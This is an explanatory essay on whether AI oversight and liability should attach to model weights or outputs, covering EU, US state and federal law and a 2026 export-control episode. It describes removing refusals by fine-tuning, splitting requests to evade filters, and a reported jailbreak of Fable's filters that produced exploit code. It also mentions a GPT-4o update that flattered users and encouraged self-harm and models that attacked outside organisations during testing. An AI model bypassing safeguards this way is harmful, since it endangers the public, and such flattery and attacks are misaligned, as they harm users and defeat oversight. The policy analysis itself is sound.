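# Should AI oversight and liability attach to model weights or to model outputs?

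## What are weights and outputs, and where can a law take hold?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in what triggers them. Some apply to the AI model itself, such as a requirement to test a model before publishing it or to get a licence before sending it abroad. Others apply to what the model produces and what people do with it, as when a court orders a chatbot's maker to pay damages for a dangerous answer. The two kinds of rule bind different people at different times, and whether a company can meet a particular duty may depend on whether it still controls the model.

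### How training makes weights and running makes outputs

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers representing text, does many multiplications and additions, and returns another list of numbers representing more text. Model weights are the numbers inside the function that the model learns in training. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the computer scientist Jeremy Howard (2024) prints the first few of the roughly seventy billion weights in Meta's Llama 3 70b: 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. The program that does the multiplying has fewer than 300 lines. Almost everything that separates a capable model from a useless one is in the weights, which are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

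Training begins with the weights set to random numbers. The developer feeds in a passage of text, the model calculates a guess at the next word, and a program compares the guess with the real next word and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the guess closer. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The model is a function, *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the input, *w* the weights and *y* the output. Training adjusts *w* to make *y* more accurate, and *w* then stays fixed when people run the model on different inputs. An output is whatever the model returns when someone runs it, such as text, code, an image or a command to another program.

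The first and longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Later, cheaper stages teach the model to do things like hold a conversation or refuse certain requests. The developer then usually builds a product, or system, around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that surrounds several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. In an AI agent, the surrounding software passes the model's outputs to other programs, so an output can delete a file or place an order before anyone has read it.

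### What a developer can still do after release

A hosted model's weights stay with the provider, and users send prompts and receive outputs. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

Every prompt to a hosted model and every answer from it passes through the provider's computers. The provider can filter and log both, ask customers who they are, and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. It can also change the model overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that file or publish a better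 one, but it has no reliable way to change or delete the copies people already have. A developer can ship a filter with open weights, but users can switch it off. Refusals that the developer has trained into the weights are part of every copy, though users can train them out.

The same lack of central control makes open weights useful. People can study the model's internals, run it without sending patient records or company secrets to a third party, and adapt it to a language that no large provider supports. Some providers offer an intermediate arrangement, letting customers retrain a hosted model for their own purposes without giving them the weights.

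That retraining is called fine-tuning. It changes an existing model's weights through further training, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Howard's example is Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72b that took about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen 2's output called the detention camps in Xinjiang a lie, while Dolphin's output said that China had detained an estimated one million or more people there. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that whoever fine-tunes a model doesn't need to know how the original developer trained it. The original developer may not know that the fine-tuning is happening.

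Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The person doing it collects pairs of *x* and *y* and fits new weights to them, without ever seeing *w*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Because distillation needs only outputs, it also works on hosted models. Even if a provider keeps its weights secret, a customer can copy some of the model's abilities from its outputs.

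### The points where a law can take hold

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI laws by the actor they target, in seven stages from chip makers to end users. One can also follow the model from the training run to the injury and ask what a law could require at each step. Oversight means duties and checks that apply before harm occurs, such as testing, reporting, licensing and monitoring. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it occurs. Either can attach at any step, although people often pair oversight with models and liability with outputs.

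| Point | What oversight could require | What liability could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | A licence for very large runs | Damage the model does while still in training |
| Stored weights | Protection against theft | Attacks using weights that a careless holder let thieves copy |
| Transfer or publication | Tests or permission before the file goes out | Foreseeable misuse of the published model |
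| Access | Identity checks on customers | Service to a customer whom the provider had reason to suspect |
| Output | Filters, logs, labels on AI-made images | A defamatory or dangerous answer |
| Use | A doctor's review of AI diagnoses | Careless reliance, or deliberate abuse |
| Harm | Incident reports, too late for the first victim but perhaps not for the second | The victim's loss |
| The company behind the model | Audits of its safety procedures | Losses that follow from bad procedures |

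The first three rows cover rules on the model, which impose duties for training, holding, transferring or publishing a model, whatever it later produces. These duties often apply once training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold. The rows for output, use and harm cover rules on outputs, which depend on what the model generates or what results from it. Access falls somewhere between because customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights.

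Curl and Rozenshtein observe that rules near the start of the line are blunt, because the same ability can be used to write a phishing email or honest marketing copy, and nobody can tell at that stage which it will be. Rules near the end can single out the bad use, but someone has to monitor how the model is used. Oversight makes most sense where harm is hard to undo, and it requires lawmakers to guess the harm in advance. Liability allows the law to develop from actual cases, but the victim bears the loss and has to go to court to shift it.

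A law that appears to regulate conduct can in practice regulate the model. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of US state bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, gives the example of a fraud statute that makes model developers jointly liable for what their users do. Such a statute forces developers to change how they build their models.

### One break-in, three models

Suppose an attacker uses code that an AI model wrote to break into a hospital's network, then shuts down the patient records. In case (a), a hosted model wrote the code. In case (b), the attacker downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on a private machine. In case (c), the attacker downloaded a version that a stranger had fine-tuned.

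In (a), tests at the end of the training run could have shown that the model writes working intrusion code, and the provider could then have added filters or held the model back. Rules on stored weights and on publication would not have helped, because the file never left the provider. The best chances to intervene are at access and output. An identity check might turn the attacker away, a filter might block the request, and the provider could later use its logs to trace the code to an account. None of this is certain to work, because the hospital's own security staff might ask for much the same code, and an attacker can split the task into innocent-looking requests. A duty on the company could have ensured that somebody was reading the logs. After the break-in, criminal law applies to the attacker's use of the code, and the hospital can sue for its loss, using the provider's records as evidence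 against the attacker and possibly against the provider too.

In (b) the developer has no account to close and no log to read, so it cannot act on access or output. If the attacker rents computing power, a rule that makes cloud companies check their customers might still help. Security rules for stored weights do not help when the developer has given the file away, though they would matter if the attacker had stolen a hosted model's weights, which would turn the first case into this one. The developer's only chances to prevent the break-in were in the tests after training and the decision to publish, so a duty on the company would have to apply there. The law on use and harm still applies in full, but the police must find the attacker without a provider's help.

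In (c), suppose the published model reliably refused to write intrusion code, and the stranger fine-tuned it until it complied. The original model would have passed ordinary tests after its first training run. Testers would have caught the danger only if they had fine-tuned the model for harm themselves, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says a worst-case assessment of open weights has to include. The stranger's own training run was probably far too small to meet any compute threshold. Theft rules are again irrelevant, and nobody filters the attacker's requests. But the stranger also published the new version online, and a law could require the hosting site to take it down. Hugging Face did something similar voluntarily with GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had fine-tuned to write hate speech. The site eventually removed it after more than 1,500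 downloads, as Harris (2023) recounts in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*. It remained available elsewhere. The attacker's use is still a crime. The hospital could seek compensation from the attacker, the stranger or the original developer. The developer may be the only one it can find and the only one that is a company.

### Two positions on where the law should attach

The two main camps agree that once weights are public, anyone can change the model and nobody can recall it, but they draw opposite conclusions from this.

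One camp would regulate how AI is deployed and used. Writing in 2024 about SB 1047, a bill then before California's legislature, Howard argued that weights do nothing until someone builds them into a running system. Inspectors can test a system for its intended purpose, but a model has no such purpose and anyone can alter it, so Howard concluded that nobody could prove a model safe before release. Requiring that proof would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the largest models. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, Howard also opposed liability for model makers, arguing that only big businesses with large legal teams could then afford to make general-purpose tools. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from legal scholarship. They argue that a rule covering every application of a model can refer only to technical features such as size and compute, which are poor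 indicators of the harm in any one application. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also holds this view, and its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* notes that the law punishes an assault with a hammer without having a special regime for hammer-making. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, argue that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, so guardrails belong around its use and consequences. Howell (2026) takes a milder position in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, asking that managing risk in the industries that apply AI count for as much as managing it in the most advanced models.

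The other camp would govern models and their release. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, called in 2023 for a pause on new open-weight releases until removing a model's safety features costs about as much as training a similar model from scratch. Harris would also have developers register and license models above either 10^26 training operations or 10 billion weights, let regulators block deployment, and make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Nearly all of these rules would also apply to hosted models, whose developers would find them easier to obey. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, argued that a general-purpose model has too many end uses to count, so regulating them one by one would fail, and that some of the extreme risks "irreducibly, come from the model". In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development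 Process* (October 2026), MacCarthy and Beier conclude that the law must cover development and testing as well as release, because models under test had attacked outside organisations that summer, before any third party had access to them.

A smaller third group would attach duties to large developers as companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose this in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

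## What do today's AI laws attach to?

Few laws fully follow either camp's plan. The European Union regulates both models and outputs in one statute, California passed one law of each kind a year apart, and the US Congress has passed a law on intimate images and introduced many bills about models. These laws differ most in their trigger, the fact that has to be true before anyone owes a duty. Some apply once a training run reaches a certain size, and others apply once somebody generates or publishes a particular kind of picture.

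### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their products. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether as a download or as a hosted service. These duties apply even if nobody has been hurt and the model has produced nothing objectionable.

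In most cases, two compute thresholds determine which rules apply to a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the lower one as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

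The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than the law presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

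Open-weight models get a partial exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the two documentation duties do not apply if the provider uses a "free and open-source licence" and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so providers of the largest open models have the same duties as providers of comparable hosted models.

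Some of those duties, such as protecting the weights against theft, fit open models badly. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, makes some allowance for this. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, report that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

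### Which models cross the line

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the weight should change takes about four more. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for those *N* counts only the part in use.

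| Run | Calculation | FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Training 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above |
| Fine-tuning the larger model on 100 million tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 | 2.4 × 10^20 | Far below |

The smaller model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, even though its weights file would be no bigger.

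The last row of the table concerns people who modify other people's models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-weight model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The fine-tuning run takes about 1/150,000 of the original compute, so the modifier would have to use 50,000 times as much to reach the threshold. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure may instead use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The run in the table is still about 14,000 times too small to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Even Dolphin, the fine-tuned version of Qwen, took only about a thousandth of the compute needed to reach the guidelines' threshold.

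The Commission intends this result. Its FAQ says that most people who adapt a model should be able to do so without a regulatory burden, and that even those who cross the compute threshold need only document their own changes. This is sensible for a hospital that adapts a model to read its own records, but the same threshold also exempts someone who trains the refusals out of a model and reposts it. Freshfields describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with compute used as a proxy for all three. Removing refusals could change the risk a great deal while using very little compute. There is some room to dispute the exemption, since the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

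Numerical thresholds also go out of date. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave an example in its 2024 *Recommendations* on open-weight models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had defined the models of concern partly by their size, "tens of billions of parameters". Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell outside that definition but beat Llama 2 70B, which met it, on several benchmarks.

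Compute would have been a better measure in that case. Meta trained the older model on about 2 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion, so the formula gives nearly the same compute for both, 8.4 × 10^23 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. But compute does no better than size on NTIA's other examples. Some tools for designing proteins and DNA have only a few hundred million parameters, and anyone can make a deepfake video on a personal computer. The AI Act tells the Commission to amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, which may keep them near the most advanced general-purpose models but won't make them cover small specialised models that are dangerous for other reasons.

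### California and New York add the size of the company

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also starts from a compute threshold, but one ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...", and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. The 400-billion-weight model in the table falls well short of that threshold, so it would have systemic risk under EU law but would not be a frontier model under SB 53.

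The heavier duties in SB 53 have a second trigger and apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Such incidents include the theft or unauthorised alteration of model weights that results in death or injury.

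New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar pattern after amendments she negotiated with the legislature. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Legislators had evidently noticed that a distilled model can inherit dangerous abilities even if its own training run uses fewer than 10^26 operations.

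Illinois has since joined them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California and New York, a big training run triggers the law, but the resulting duties mostly concern the company's procedures. A developer in either state that has published its framework and its report can release the weights without permission.

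### Three laws against the same kind of image

Laws on outputs are easiest to compare when they address the same harm. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom have all responded to AI-made sexual images, but each intervenes at a different point.

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 applies to publication. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including digital forgeries, defined as computer-made images "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts must also take such an image down within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Act places no duties on the maker of the image model, so it applies in the same way whether the weights are open or hosted, and regardless of what the model is for. The platform's duty to remove an image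 cannot begin until the image is online.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, attaches to the product. It bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers "nudification" apps, which exist to undress people in photographs, and systems with legitimate uses that lack adequate safeguards, where the forbidden image is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

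So the EU defines the harm by the output and places the duty on whoever supplies the system. The preamble to the amendments lists measures a provider might take: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Only the first two affect the weights. The provider of a hosted service can do all of them. Under the preamble, other providers should make corrections that are reasonable given how they distributed the system, and open-source releases are listed as an example.

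How far the ban applies to open weights will depend on the words "significant technical modification". If users can get forbidden images by deleting a line of code that calls a filter, the provider will struggle to argue that the modification was significant. If they have to collect images and fine-tune the model, the provider has a better case, although fine-tuning costs little. The ban also covers AI systems, and under the AI Act's preamble a model isn't a system until somebody adds components such as a user interface. A weights file posted alone might therefore fall outside the ban, while the same file packaged with a simple image-making program would not.

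The UK government has proposed intervening even earlier. Its Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The tool has to be "made or adapted" for that purpose, so the offence as drafted doesn't cover a general image model that somebody could misuse. It does cover a version fine-tuned on abuse images, even if the model sits on a private computer and nobody can prove it has produced an image. This rule applies to the model because of its outputs, and it targets the person who did the fine-tuning, whom the EU's compute guideline would miss.

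Making an output illegal creates a problem for safety testing. To find out whether a model will produce child abuse images, a tester has to try to produce them, which is a crime. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to let approved AI developers and child-protection groups run such tests lawfully. The EU's amendments make legitimate testing a defence to the ban on systems that generate child abuse material, where national law allows such testing.

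### Labels on outputs, and the developers who can't enforce them

A milder kind of output rule requires a label. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, deepfakes have needed a visible label, and AI-generated content has had to carry a machine-readable mark (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable mark. Missing or inadequate marks can cost a provider €15 million or 3% of turnover.

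A provider that runs its own image generator can label every file as AI-generated before the user sees it. With open weights, the user runs the program and can usually remove the labelling step. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, tried to deal with this through contracts. A provider with more than a million monthly users must require its licensees to keep the labelling function, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. This can work when a provider has a few dozen known licensees, but an open-source licence normally gives permanent permission to anyone who downloads the software, and the developer has no list of those people.

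The same mismatch has come up in a California law unrelated to AI outputs. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, recounts how the Digital Age Assurance Act required operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range on to apps. That suits Apple and Microsoft, which have user accounts, but many versions of Linux, the free operating system, have no central accounts and depend on volunteers. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the bill to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or application on terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado did much the same.

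Slater concludes that a developer's duties should match what it actually knows and controls, which is different from exempting everything open. This principle works well for age checks, because the big commercial systems reach most children and the exemption loses little. It works less well for AI-made images, because people who want to avoid a label or a filter can switch to the exempt tool. An exemption based on control is fair to the developer, but someone else, such as the platform that hosts the output, then has to deal with it.

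### Washington's turn from monitoring to approval

The US federal government began with a modest rule on models. Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues recount. In its 2024 recommendations, NTIA advised against restricting the release of weights at that point, though it didn't rule out doing so later. It lacked evidence about how much risk open weights added to what hosted models and other technology already posed. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and then act, either on access to the weights or at a later stage, such as access to the physical materials that a weapon needs. It suggested watching hosted models for early warning, because open models tend to catch up with them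 after a delay that it called the "policymaking runway". Restrictions would be most effective before a capability appeared in any open model, since afterwards it might be impossible to remove. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this.

In 2026 a hosted model prompted federal action. Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, and on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes these as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". By that description, coverage depends on a model's capability relative to other models, so the threshold moves whenever a better model appears,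 and nobody can calculate it in advance from a training run.

The order disclaims any intention to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center, a progressive think tank, argues that such a requirement exists anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model widely after the administration gave its approval in July. OpenAI's caution was very likely connected to Commerce's action. It is much less clear how the government decides such cases, because it has not published the framework it finished in August.

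The framework is known through reporting. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a process in which companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, and reports that the text explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. If so, the government most closely scrutinizes models that their providers can still filter, monitor and withdraw. One practical reason is that many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which have no interest in the US government's goodwill. Officials have considered other tools for those models, including trade restrictions and making American companies that host them accept liability for security breaches. The White House has also turned to companies' procedures, and its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

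Bills in Congress would replace these arrangements with a statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and the Democrat Lori Trahan was among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties depended on the size of the frontier developer and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill resembled the state laws in these respects, and its sponsors hoped to spare companies from having to follow each state's law separately.

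Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's bill, FRONTIER, is the least prescriptive. Under MONITOR, the trigger would be release, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, much as the administration now arranges informally. The regulator could reverse a mistaken approval of a hosted model, but not of open weights.

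## Is sharing weights, or answering a prompt, an export?

The Commerce Department used an export law to force two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. A weights file can leave the country like any other file. But when someone in Toronto types a question into a hosted American model, the weights stay where they are and only the answer goes to Canada. Commerce treated that as an export too. Nobody knows whether it had the power to do so, because the customer who sued over the order dropped the case before a judge ruled.

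### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items with possible military uses. Weapons and military equipment fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. Both cover information as well as objects. In the EAR, "technology" means, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing recipe.

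Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines two kinds of export that matter for AI. One is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes emailing a file abroad. The other, a deemed export, is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. This counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals" don't count as foreign, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, which a compiler produces from human-readable source code for machines to run.

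A deemed export requires a "release". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines this as either a foreign person's inspection of an item that "reveals" technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay, the agency explained when it wrote these definitions that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

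With a few exceptions, the regulations don't cover published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software is published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is one way to do this, according to SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide for staff at a physics laboratory in California. One of the exceptions, for some encryption software, is left over from disputes that reached the courts in the 1990s.

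An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. BIS gives sensitive items an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and whether the exporter needs a licence depends mainly on that number, the destination and the recipient.

### The short life of the control on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control classification number for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also capped exports of advanced chips country by country. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay that quotes the rule, ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. California later chose the same threshold for SB 53.

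The E in 4E091 classifies model weights as technology rather than software, which would be marked with a D. A weights file looks a lot like object code, since a machine runs it and no human can read it. If weights were classified only as object code, a company could give them to any foreign employee in the United States without making a deemed export.

Sources disagree about how the rule ended. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. The Harvard essay dates the rescission to May 2025, and the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), mentions only a "non-enforcement policy". Commerce announced the rescission in a press release on 13 May 2025, almost four months after the inauguration. The announcement covered the whole Diffusion Rule, including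 the country caps and 4E091, but left older chip controls in place. The sources probably differ on what Commerce did because an agency can't repeal a regulation by press release. It has to publish a notice in the Federal Register. Commerce said it would do that later and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Mayer Brown's wording, thirteen months after the announcement, suggests that Commerce had still not formally repealed the rule, and it may never have done so. Either way, a company with closed weights did not have to apply for a licence in practice.

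### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strict filters and went on general sale, while Mythos had looser ones and went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair security flaws. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then used prompts that got around Fable's filters. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

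The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, cutting foreigners off from Fable kept very little from them, at least with respect to what Amazon discovered.

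On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Such letters let BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for something. BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

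Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that Commerce had never used this provision against a commercial AI model. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to "military-intelligence" use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

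The second ground fits Lutnick's order poorly. The section concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Lutnick also didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but says that a worldwide requirement on this ground has no precedent.

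Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. But it objected to recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak, arguing that no leading developer could release anything under that standard. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

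Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, addressed the first question at a hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

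By then Lutnick had already withdrawn the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June he lifted it on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

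Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, sets out the terms of the withdrawal. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Very little of this concerns borders. The government dropped a licence requirement on a model in return for promises about the company's conduct, after the company had built a better filter on the model's outputs.

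Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, which leaves Commerce free to try the same legal theory again. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said that until there are clear rules, every company building on American AI "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

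### Does using a model release it?

If Lutnick had controlled only the weights, export law would have supported the control, or come close to it. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would not have affected ordinary users. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people the company needed to fix the problem. To reach customers, Commerce needed the broader theory that letting someone use a model is a way of releasing it.

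The wording of the regulations weighs against treating an answer to a prompt as an export of the model. A release by inspection has to reveal technology, and a user who sends a prompt gets back an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. An answer about the French Revolution, for example, reveals nothing about how to build Fable.

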